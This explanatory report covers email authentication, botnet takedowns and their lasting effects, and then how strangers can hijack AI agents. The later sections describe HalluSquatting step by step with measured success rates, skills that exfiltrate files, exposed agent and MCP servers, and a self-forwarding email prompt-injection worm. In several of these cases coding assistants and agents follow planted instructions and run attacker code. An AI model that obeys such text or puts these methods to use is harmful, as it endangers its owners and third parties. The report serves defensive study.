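IPv6, the newer version of IP addresses, creates the opposite problem. An ordinary home connection usually comes with at least 18 billion billion addresses, so a sender can use a new one for every message. Domain names are a more stable basis for reputation. A company usually keeps its domain when it changes its mail provider, and a domain can have its own record even if thousands of others share its server. Levine describes lists that give each domain a reputation score, but in 2010 lists of domains were far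 less common than lists of addresses.

A reputation tied to a name is useless if senders can forge the name. Three email checks now make forgery harder: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).

| Check | What the receiver does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Compares the sending machine's IP address with a list published by the domain in the return address, which readers rarely see | That domain allows this machine to send its mail |
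| DKIM | Checks a digital signature in the message against a key published by the signing domain | That domain signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
| DMARC | Checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain that readers see authorised the message |

DMARC is needed because a fraudster can register a domain, set up SPF and DKIM for it, and pass both checks while writing a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC fails the message because the domain in the "From" line doesn't match the one that passed the checks, and the bank can publish a request that receivers reject such messages or put them in the spam folder. Legitimate mail sometimes fails too. Forwarding breaks SPF because the message now comes from the forwarder's machine, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature.

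Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more messages a day to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. The spam limit is needed because authentication proves only where a message came from. A spammer can buy a new domain for a few dollars, configure it correctly and pass every check. Receivers can treat unknown domains with suspicion, but this also makes it harder for honest new senders to get their mail delivered.

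Authentication helps even less when a stranger can send mail through an established account. The forty insults from the bookseller's account would pass all three checks, because her mail provider sent them and her domain had authorised that provider. Her good record would help the insults reach the chess players' inboxes, and the players' complaints would then count against her ordinary mail. Attackers therefore have the most to gain from hijacking accounts with the best reputations.

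## How were botnets taken down, and did the results last?

Blocklists made a hijacked computer less useful to spammers, but the computer stayed infected and attackers could still use it for other purposes. To stop that, defenders had to cut off the attackers' control of the computers.

To run a botnet, an attacker needs a way to recruit machines, a command channel to send them orders, and a task for them to do. Some attackers recruit with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Others guess the factory passwords of routers and cameras, or rely on a manufacturer that installs malicious software (malware) on its products before selling them. In a simple botnet, the command channel is a server with a fixed domain name, which every infected machine contacts from time to time to get orders. The task might be sending spam, stealing passwords, or flooding a website with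 so much traffic that nobody else can reach it, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

Defenders have tried to disrupt each of these parts:

| Action | Who can take it | Effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers or domain names | Police or companies with a court order | The attacker loses contact with the machines | The infections |
| Running a sinkhole, a server that receives the traffic infected machines meant for their controller | Whoever controls the domain names | Defenders see which machines call in | The infections |
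| Arresting the operators | Police | Orders stop, unless partners are still free | The infections and the malware's code |
| Removing the malware remotely | Police with a court order | The machines no longer obey the attacker | The weakness that let the malware in |
| Quarantining customers | Internet providers | Infected machines lose most of their connection until the owner acts | Infections at other providers |
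| Blocking one kind of traffic | Internet providers | Infected machines cannot do one task | Every other task |

### How large can a botnet grow?

A simple formula helps to compare these actions. If an attacker infects machines at a steady rate and can command every infected machine, then:

machines under control = new infections per day × average days infected

Suppose an attacker infects 2,000 machines a day and each stays infected for 30 days on average. The botnet levels off at 60,000 machines, because at that size as many machines drop out each day as join. If owners cleaned their machines after 3 days instead of 30, the botnet would level off at 6,000.

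If owners are as slow as before but the police seize the command server, the number of machines under the attacker's control falls from 60,000 to zero the same day, which no cleaning campaign could achieve. But the machines are still infected, and if the attacker regains contact five days later, he will control about 50,000 of them again. Even an attacker who permanently loses every old machine can set up a new server, keep infecting 2,000 machines a day, and have up to 20,000 after ten days.

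Cutting the command channel stops a botnet quickly, but the effect lasts only if the attacker cannot build another channel. Cleaning infected machines is slower and has to continue for as long as the attacker keeps recruiting new ones. The same would be true of hijacked agents.

### Conficker: a botnet without a controller

Defenders cut off the Conficker worm's operators from the computers it had infected, but they failed to get those computers cleaned up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the worm began breaking into Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch.

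Conficker had no fixed command server to seize. Each day, every infected machine calculated a new list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The attackers could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one name to send out orders, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group. The group was voluntary and relied largely on the registries' control over who can register a name. Researchers had worked out how the worm calculated its lists of domain names, so the group could register or block the names before the attackers got to them, and point many of them to sinkholes.

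Small errors on two occasions in March let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a new version. This version generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than a hundred domain endings, and it let infected machines pass updates to each other. In April the attackers used these machines to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. The FBI and police in several other countries arrested members of the ring in 2011.

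By then the attackers had lost most of the botnet and abandoned it. Asghari and colleagues studied the sinkhole's records up to September 2014 to see how quickly the machines were cleaned up. An infected computer can appear under many addresses, which can distort the count. German internet providers typically gave each customer a new address every 24 hours, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than the Netherlands, where customers could keep an address for months. Counting addresses by the hour largely removed this distortion.

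Conficker kept spreading by itself, and the number of infected machines peaked only around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began its work. In the median country, the number then fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Six years after the group cut off the attackers, nearly a million machines were still infected. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions that the worm could infect.

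Six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that told internet providers about infected customers and helped those customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. Providers may have ignored the reports because Conficker no longer had a controller and seemed harmless. But a machine that still had Conficker was also open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter count, which compared the two lists day by day, put the overlap at 6%.

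### Mirai and the walled garden

Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings about Conficker. To get customers' attention, a provider can cut off their internet access, and researchers tested this against Mirai, a botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices. Mirai spread mainly by trying factory passwords that owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections. Its attacks temporarily crippled several high-profile services in September 2016, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

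Arrests did not end Mirai. Its three creators pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017, but one of them had published the source code more than a year earlier, and other criminals were running their own versions. Each version had its own command channel, so seizing one channel could not stop the others.

For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. The provider received daily reports of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation. It moved each reported customer into a "walled garden", where web browsing led to a page explaining the infection and how to remove it, except for 41 websites that still worked, including online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by reporting what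 they had done on a form. Those quarantined repeatedly within 30 days lost this option and had to ask the provider's staff. The provider released everyone else after 30 days, even if they had done nothing.

In the experiment, 123 infected customers were randomly assigned to be quarantined by their provider, only emailed, or left alone for two weeks. After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those emailed and 74% of those left alone. The small gap between the last two groups could easily be chance. The median infection lasted 26 hours among quarantined customers and 66 hours among those left alone.

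If the average time infected fell as much as the median, the size formula implies that quarantine would shrink a botnet by about 60%, assuming recruitment continued at the same rate. But the provider could quarantine only customers it knew were infected, and on a typical day Shadowserver reported about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected. If quarantine reached a tenth of infections, the botnet would shrink by about 6%.

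Three quarters of the customers who heard nothing from their provider were rid of Mirai within two weeks, partly because it is easy to remove. It does not survive a restart, so unplugging an infected camera removes it. But the camera keeps its old password, and in laboratory tests Mirai reinfected such devices within minutes. Even so, of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only five showed signs of infection again over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few did. Many customers had misunderstood the problem, and some had tried to clean the infected device by running antivirus software on their computers.

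Quarantine requires no court order, because the provider controls the connection. But a household can lose most of its internet access because of one infected camera. The provider did not quarantine its business customers, whose infections lasted a median of 198 hours, or the customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues doubted that many providers would adopt quarantine, because they have little incentive to pay for it.

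### Blocking port 25

During the 2000s, many internet providers adopted a cheaper way to stop infected machines from sending spam. They began to block home customers' connections to port 25 on other companies' machines. Mail servers accept messages from one another on this port, one of the numbered channels for internet traffic. A home user's mail program doesn't need it, because the program can log in to the mail company's server with a password, usually on port 587, and leave the delivery to that server. Infected computers could still run spam software, but the block kept their messages from leaving the provider's network.

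The block works from the first minute of an infection because the provider doesn't need to know which customers are infected. It also keeps working without new investigations or court orders. The innocent users it affects are mainly the few people who run a mail server at home. They have to ask for an exception or pay for a business connection.

Spammers could get around the port block by sending through the provider's own mail server, using the infected customer's account. This may be one reason Spamhaus saw a growing share of spam coming from providers' main servers in 2005. This route is easier for the provider to control, because it can count the messages from each account and stop one that suddenly sends thousands. But blocking a port doesn't stop an infected computer from stealing passwords or joining a DDoS attack.

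### Police inside the botnet

Police cut off Emotet's command channel and also removed the malware from infected computers. Emotet spread through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took over its servers under the authority of their national courts and prosecutors. They used the botnet's own update system to send infected computers a new file, which connected them to police servers and removed Emotet on 25 April. The file did not remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet.

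Emotet returned in November 2021, when TrickBot, another botnet, started installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. The police takedown had reduced the number of infected machines to almost nothing, but some of the people behind Emotet were still free and had partners who could supply new ones.

American police also remove malware remotely. Since December 2016, a federal rule has let a single judge approve a search of hacked computers across five or more court districts. The Justice Department describes one such court-authorised operation in 2024 against a botnet built by Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing. The company's customers could log in to a website, choose infected devices and send them malicious commands from a menu. The FBI took over the servers and sent the devices commands that disabled the malware.

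The devices' owners did not have to agree beforehand, and most had probably never noticed the infection. They benefit if the removal commands work, but a faulty command could break thousands of devices at once. Remote removal also does not stop anyone from using the same malware again. In early 2024, a court authorised an operation against Moobot, a botnet related to Mirai. In August 2026, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described an exposed server that contained Moobot's source code and records of active attacks.

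Domain seizures have caused worse harm to bystanders. In June 2014 a Nevada court allowed Microsoft to take over 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers used them to connect to machines at home. Microsoft meant to block only the names criminals were using, but its servers could not handle the traffic, and No-IP reported that millions of innocent users lost service.

### Operation Endgame

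Since 2024, Europol and police in Europe and North America have worked with more than 30 public and private partners on a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame. The takedowns mainly target the programs that criminals use to get into computers before stealing data or installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The operation therefore aims to stop criminals from taking over new computers, as well as to cut the channels they use to control infected ones.

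In June 2026, police removed SocGholish malware from 15,000 websites, according to *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026). In the same round of takedowns, they also targeted two other kinds of malware, Amadey and StealC, and recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

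In the next round, on 12 November, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains, Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Their targets included Gootloader, which criminals had hidden on hacked websites offering fake legal documents. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and caused losses of about $28.8 million. The police cleaned 681 of these websites.

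Each country used its own legal powers. The Dutch police acted under the national public prosecutor's office, as they explain in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). American authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized domains registered in the United States, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026). The police passed the stolen logins they found to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check for their own.

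The police targeted StealC in both rounds, dismantling another 102 servers connected to it less than five months after the June seizures. Either they had missed these servers the first time or StealC's operators had replaced the ones they lost. The numbers of seized servers and domains show how much work the police did, but what matters for victims is how many machines the attackers could still command a month later, which those numbers don't measure.

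### Command channels that nobody can seize

Some attackers design their command channels to survive a seizure. Machines in the Sality botnet, for example, passed orders to each other without a central server. The botnet lasted 23 years before police and security experts dismantled it, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*.

A newer method is to store the address of the current command server on a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy and nobody can delete. If defenders seize the server, the attacker publishes a new address and the infected machines look it up. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned in December 2021 that the operators of Glupteba, a botnet of Windows computers, would probably use the Bitcoin blockchain this way to recover.

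Even so, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported 78% fewer infected machines a year later. Google had also closed accounts that the operators used to spread the malware, which may have made it harder for them to replace lost machines. The operators resumed work on some non-Google platforms and other kinds of devices, which the figure doesn't fully cover.

Kimwolf, the largest DDoS botnet of early 2026, recovered in a similar way. In March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against it and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million routers, cameras and other devices. According to Krebs on Security (2026), investigators from the US Department of Defense executed warrants to seize domains and virtual servers. An arrest followed in May. But according to Bada (2026) in *Boîtiers Android TV*, a new version of Kimwolf had been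 running since February and kept its address book on the Ethereum blockchain.

An earlier effort to stop Kimwolf from infecting new devices seems to have done more lasting damage. Kimwolf had infected millions of TV boxes very quickly through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Badly secured services also let customers reach other devices on the same home network, which Kimwolf's operators then infected. In January the security startup Synthient published how this worked, and dozens of proxy services fixed the flaw. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets whose attacks network operators could handle far more easily.

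In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that police action had had an effect and that the number of DDoS attacks might be falling, but that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers were making attacks more intense.

### Proxy networks that buy from each other

Residential proxy networks are the botnets most like open relays, because they exist to pass on other people's traffic. Some people agree to share their connection for money, but many have bought an infected TV box or installed an app with hidden proxy software. When criminals use the connection, websites may treat the household's own traffic as suspicious, or its internet provider may block it.

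In January 2026 Google used legal action to take down domains of IPIDEA, a large Chinese network. Lumen, an American network company, had been counting about 8.5 million machines a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers. Within days the number fell by about 40%, to around 5 million, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. Counting connected machines is a better measure than counting seized domains, because it shows how many machines the operator could still reach.

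After the IPIDEA takedown, its customers could switch to NetNut, a competitor owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. NetNut then became much more popular, as the proxy researcher Benjamin Brundage explained in Krebs (2026), *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*. Its network had at least 2 million devices, and in a single week in June, 316 groups of attackers, including spies and criminals, appeared to be using it.

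In July the FBI and the criminal investigators of the US tax agency seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google (2026) disabled accounts that NetNut used for its command channel, and used Android's built-in protection to disable apps containing NetNut's software. Google estimated that these actions removed millions of devices from the network. But it found that proxy companies respond to a takedown by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it under their own names, as IPIDEA had been doing since January. A company can thus replace its lost machines without infecting new ones. Google concluded that defenders would have to act against several connected networks for the effect to last.

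Google next targeted a supplier, the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong, which had arranged for more than 1.3 million of its TV boxes to load malware when the buyer first switched them on. Videostrong then sold criminals access to the boxes and installed software for several proxy networks on them. On 2 November Google announced that it had cut ties with Videostrong, taken legal action against the domains and servers behind the botnet, and fixed the weakness that let the malware onto new boxes. Google estimates that the action will cut off at least 10 million more infected devices, including some karaoke machines and medical equipment, but acknowledges that the proxy networks have other ways of getting their software onto people's devices.

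## How could a stranger take over many agents at once?

Botnet operators take over machines with worms, guessed passwords or products that come with malware. Text alone can also be enough to hijack an agent. How many agents a text can reach depends mostly on where the attacker puts it.

### Messages to a single agent

An attacker can write to an agent directly, for instance by emailing an assistant that reads its owner's inbox, by sending a calendar invitation or by sharing a document. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published attacks on real products work this way and need a way to reach a chosen victim.

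Email costs almost nothing to send, so the attacker could write to a million people. But many of them would have no agent reading their mail, and mail providers could recognise the repeated text and filter it out. Some agents have no inbox. A programmer's coding assistant, for example, reads the programmer's requests, the files on the computer and whatever it fetches from the internet, so a stranger can reach it only through one of those.

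### Text that many agents fetch

The attacker can instead hijack many agents with one text by leaving it online and waiting for them to fetch it, as the stranger did on the wholesaler's page.

To take over many agents at once, a stranger has to get malicious instructions in front of all of them, which is difficult. Anyone can put instructions on their own website, but few agents will visit it. A popular page would reach far more agents, but the attacker usually has to break into a well-protected server to change it. Comments and reviews partly avoid this problem because they let strangers write on popular pages. However, the site's operator can delete a malicious comment, which protects every later visitor.

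Spira and colleagues found another way around it. Agents sometimes make up the address of a popular resource, and an attacker can register that address before an agent requests it. The study calls this HalluSquatting, from "hallucination" (a model confidently making something up) and "squatting" (registering a name to profit from other people's mistakes).

### How HalluSquatting works

Programmers share much of their software on the website GitHub, in project folders called repositories. A repository's address consists of the name of the owner's account and the name of the project. People tend to remember only the project, so they ask a coding assistant to "clone" it, meaning to copy it to their computer, and leave the assistant to fill in the owner. If the project is newer than the model's training data, the model may guess. The attack exploits these guesses in four steps:

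1. The attacker picks a project that has recently become popular.
2. The attacker asks several models for its address many times and notes which wrong answers keep coming back.
3. The attacker registers one of the wrong addresses and places instructions for agents there.
4. A user asks an assistant for the real project. The assistant fetches the attacker's version and follows the instructions in it, which might tell it to install a program that gives the attacker control of the computer.

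Spira and colleagues carried out more than 14,000 runs to see how often models guess wrong. In the largest experiment, they asked six models for the addresses of 15 repositories, 100 times each. The answers were wrong 92.4% of the time for the ten repositories created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for the five created between 2013 and 2018. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a 2025 repository, the model never gave the right owner.

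Most of the wrong answers would have been useless to an attacker. Many named an account that already belonged to somebody else, and some contained only a placeholder. Twenty-seven percent of the answers about recent repositories gave an address that an attacker could have registered directly.

The attacker also needs models to repeat the same mistake. For some repositories, a model gave one answer more than 90% of the time, while in the most varied case a model produced 91 different addresses. But models from different companies often made the same mistake, so an attacker who registered one address could reach users of several models. For each of the ten recent repositories, at least one of the ten most common answers was an address that an attacker could register.

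### The effect of a web search

Models guess less if the assistant looks the address up first. In 1,500 runs with the coding assistant Cursor CLI, 1,381 produced a usable address. Of the addresses, 93.4% were correct when the assistant had searched the web, while 99.1% were wrong when it had not. The assistant decided when to search, so this was not a randomised comparison. But a model has no other way to learn the address of a project that is newer than its training data, so the search very probably made the difference.

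How often the assistant searched depended on its model and on how the user phrased the request. When told to clone a repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When the user asked for the command that would clone it, Gemini's rate fell to 2% and Claude's rose to 49%. Error rates also differed between software versions. With Gemini, a January version of Cursor CLI got one repository's address wrong in at least 65% of runs, and an April version got it wrong in about 6% when just told to clone it. Searching did not always prevent errors. All three models tested were wrong about half the time on one repository whose name clashed with another's, even with the wording that worked best elsewhere.

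### From a wrong address to a hijacked computer

Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack. They registered the wrong address most likely to come up for a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices, and asked each of six coding assistants for the project 20 times.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps, and two similar assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Owners can extend all three with add-ons called skills from the ClawHub marketplace. When a user asked for an add-on by its displayed name, the assistant often changed the name, for example by dropping a word, and searched for an add-on that didn't exist. This happened in 127 of 140 requests for 14 add-ons. They had chosen add-ons whose names were likely to cause the problem, so the rate for all add-ons is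 probably lower.

The table shows some of the results for attacks that tried to run the attacker's code.

| Assistant | Fetched the attacker's version | Then ran the code | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cursor, with Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| OpenClaw, with Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
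| OpenClaw, with GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

An attack's overall success rate is the share of trials in which the assistant fetched the attacker's version, multiplied by the share of those in which it ran the code. Windsurf fetched the attacker's version every time and ran the code in 13 of 20 trials, for an overall rate of 65%. Copilot Chat usually avoided the wrong address but ran the code every time it used that address. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 always fetched the attacker's add-on, but the model read the scripts first and sometimes refused to run them. Across all the attacks in the study, including some that misused the assistant's own tools instead of running code, the success rate was 20 to 65% against coding assistants and 40 to 100% against OpenClaw and its relatives.

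These rates are rough. With 20 trials, Windsurf's true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. All the trials with coding assistants used a single repository, and the models agreed more on a wrong address for that repository than for any of the ten recent repositories in the main experiment. Some assistants, including Windsurf, ran the code only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

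For ethical reasons, the researchers published only harmless copies and added the malicious parts on their own machines, so GitHub's and ClawHub's malware scanners had nothing to detect. ClawHub replied that an attacker would also have to get past its security reviews. It agreed that mistaken names were a risk and was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under unclaimed names is normal and that the risk comes from the agents. OpenClaw attributed the attack to the owner's decision to install an add-on, and Google passed the report to a product team.

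### From a success rate to a number of agents

None of these percentages shows how many agents an attacker could take over. The formula for the size of a botnet starts from the number of new infections per day, which for this attack would be:

new hijacks per day = requests per day × share sent to the attacker's address × share that then run the attacker's instructions

Suppose 10,000 people a day ask their assistants for a newly popular project by name. If 10% of the assistants go to the attacker's address and half of those run the instructions, the attacker gains 500 agents a day. The total is 1,000 if GitHub removes the attacker's version after two days, and 15,000 if it takes 30 days. The same attack on a project with 100 requests a day would gain ten agents in two days.

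Those inputs are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Spira and colleagues measured the two shares in the laboratory, for a few projects and products. They did not measure how many people ask for a project by its bare name, how often assistants make the mistake in everyday use, or how long a malicious copy would stay online. They did publish harmless add-ons under mistaken names, and counting how many strangers' agents installed them could have given a first estimate, but they report no such count.

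The attacker would also have to keep finding new targets, because a project's popularity fades and the next generation of models may have learned its address in training. Removing the attacker's version protects later users, but agents that were already hijacked can remain so and receive new orders. Planted text can stay in an agent's memory for weeks, as Chu describes, and a program installed on the computer can keep contacting the attacker.

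### Malicious add-ons

An attacker can also openly publish an add-on, such as a skill, and get people to install it. A skill is a set of written instructions for the agent, often with program code. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to disguise them as something else.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for editing presentations. Its instructions had the agent finish each job by running a backup script, which sent the presentation to an outside server. A reviewer has to read the instruction and the script together to see the theft, because the instruction looks like routine housekeeping and many legitimate scripts upload files.

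Publishing malicious add-ons was very easy in early 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher on ClawHub needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, analysts had attributed at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular add-ons and inflated the download counts and ratings of their own add-ons so that these appeared first.

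Zhao and colleagues made the most thorough later count, collecting 66,157 add-ons from ClawHub on 20 April. Their software flagged 2,473 as suspicious. They ran these in isolation, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of all those collected. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the malicious add-ons. When the researchers checked again on 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still in ClawHub's records, each labelled as malicious or suspicious.

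Earlier audits found a much higher share. According to Zhao and colleagues, the security firm Koi reported 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or about 12%. The share may have fallen because ClawHub removed many malicious add-ons while honest publishers added tens of thousands of new ones, but the auditors also used different methods. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 cases because its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. It also counted an add-on again each time someone republished it under a new name.

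The number of malicious add-ons is a poor guide to the number of hijacked agents, because an add-on does nothing until an owner installs it and these counts do not include installations. Because so few publishers were responsible, ClawHub could remove most of the malicious add-ons by acting against a handful of accounts. But delisting an add-on does not delete the files already installed on owners' machines.

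The add-ons in the February campaign mainly stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency from the people who installed them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns and behaved much like earlier malicious software packages. An attacker could also use add-ons to make agents attack third parties, but most publishers of malicious add-ons seem to have preferred to steal from the agents' owners.

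### Exposed agent servers

An attacker can take over some agents without planting anything for the model to read. By default, only the owner's machine can open OpenClaw's control panel, but some owners put the panel on the public internet so they can use it from elsewhere. Anyone who gets into it can give the agent orders. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, documents a case from January in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed panels and showed that an intruder could use them to get stored passwords and run commands.

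Attackers and defenders can both find exposed panels by trying internet addresses one after another, as Bernstein did for mail servers. The scanning company Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January, according to its report *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Another security company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 in February (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*), and Censys counted more than 54,000 in July (Sabin 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). These counts are broadly consistent with steady growth. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much higher figure of about 500,000 for late March, but it takes this number from other people's reports, and Censys' July count was only about a ninth as large.

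Most of the exposed panels that Censys found in January required a secret token for access. But a token doesn't protect a panel if the software behind it has a flaw, and SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it found to be vulnerable.

The most exposed product is n8n, ahead of OpenClaw. It is a program for automating office work that can link AI models to other services and stores the passwords for them. Censys found nearly 114,000 n8n servers in July, and about 77,000 ran a version with a recently disclosed critical flaw. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in total, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable. Many of these servers run databases and other supporting software rather than agents.

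The closest modern equivalent of an open mail relay may be an exposed tool server. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol does not require callers to log in, because its designers expected most tool servers to run on the owner's machine or a trusted network. If an owner puts a tool server on the public internet without adding a login, a stranger can use its tools without having to fool a model.

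Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 exposed MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. Judging by the names of their tools, 687 of the April services offered control over a computer, and 145 handled email, text messages or notifications. Any service that sends email for any caller is an open relay in the original sense of the term.

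But Censys read the lists of tools without trying to use them, so it does not know how many would have worked for a stranger. It also suspected that at least one alarming server was a decoy set up to attract attackers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested how such servers behaved and confirmed just 640 working servers in July after searching eleven kinds of sources.

Other exposed systems were built for attacks. In November the Shadowserver Foundation announced in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) that it now scans daily for 15 tools that direct agents to break into computers. It found about 4,200 exposed instances of these tools, according to *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026). These don't belong in a count of ordinary assistants that a stranger might hijack.

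Attackers can use this route only against servers they can connect to. They normally cannot reach an agent on a laptop behind a home router, or one that runs inside a provider's own systems. But a single software flaw may let them into thousands of reachable servers at once, and owners can fix it only by installing an update.

### Messages that spread themselves

An attacker could also take over many agents by sending a message containing an instruction to forward it, which would then spread without further work by the attacker. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated such a message in 2024, using assistants that read and answer email. According to Spira and colleagues, who include all three, each email caused the next assistant to pass the instructions on, and an attacker could use the chain to send spam or leak private data.

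Whether such a message spreads depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent recruits on average:

new hijacks per hijacked agent = people written to × share whose agents read mail unsupervised × share of those agents that obey

If each hijacked agent writes to 40 people, 5% of them have agents that read their mail unsupervised, and a third of those agents obey the message, then each hijack leads to about 0.67 more. An outbreak that starts with one agent would die out after reaching about three in total. If 15% of people had such agents, each hijack would lead to two more, and the number of new hijacks would double each round until there were no new agents left to hijack.

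In this example, the message starts to spread widely once more than 7.5% of people have such agents. Below that level, even repeated attacks would produce only small outbreaks, so the risk could look smaller than it is while more people give agents access to their mail. Defenders can bring the number of new hijacks per hijacked agent back below one by lowering any of the three factors. A mail company can limit how many people an account writes to in an hour, or filter the message once it recognises the text, and a model provider can update its model so that fewer agents obey. An attacker could make filtering harder by telling each agent to reword the message before passing it on.

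## What have hijacked agents done to third parties, and how large could it get?

An attacker who hijacked thousands of agents would still have to find a use for them, as a botnet operator does. The attacker can exploit an agent's network address, its owner's accounts and contacts, its computing power, or its model's skill.

| What the attacker borrows | What the attacker could do to a third party | Where attackers get this already |
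|---|---|---|
| Network address | Send hostile requests to a website from an address with a clean record | Residential proxies and botnets |
| Accounts and contacts | Write to people who know the owner, or post and place orders in the owner's name | Stolen passwords |
| Computing power | Crack passwords stolen from somebody else | Botnets and rented servers |
| The model's skill | Find a way into a company's server, or write a different fraudulent message to each recipient | Skilled criminals, and models the attacker pays for |

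One attack can use several of these. The attacker who sent insults to the chess club used both the bookseller's mail account and the model's ability to find the members and write to each of them.

Attackers have little reason to hijack agents for their IP addresses alone, because residential proxy networks already rent out millions of addresses. Access to an owner's accounts is harder to get elsewhere. Someone who steals an email password still has to pass the provider's login checks and imitate the owner, whereas the agent is already logged in and may be able to read years of the owner's emails to learn how they write. An attacker who wants a model's skills can pay for one, but using a stranger's agent saves money and leaves no account in the attacker's name.

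The evidence for these uses has three grades. An attack is demonstrated if it worked in a researcher's own test, attempted if a real attacker tried it with no known success, and harmful if it hurt somebody.

### Crawlers that followed hostile links

Programs that read strangers' pages and act on what they find are much older than language models. Search engine crawlers, for example, fetch a page and later fetch the pages it links to. *Against the System* (Zalewski, 2001), an article in the hackers' magazine Phrack, described a way to use crawlers to attack third parties.

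Zalewski put a short page online and waited a few weeks. Its links led to a test machine and contained the kind of text that makes a badly written program run an attacker's command. Crawlers from AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other services found the page, and many came back to follow the links. Some crawlers skipped links to scripts or to unusual ports, but most of the powerful crawlers followed them. If the links had led to somebody else's vulnerable server, its owner would have seen an attack coming from AltaVista.

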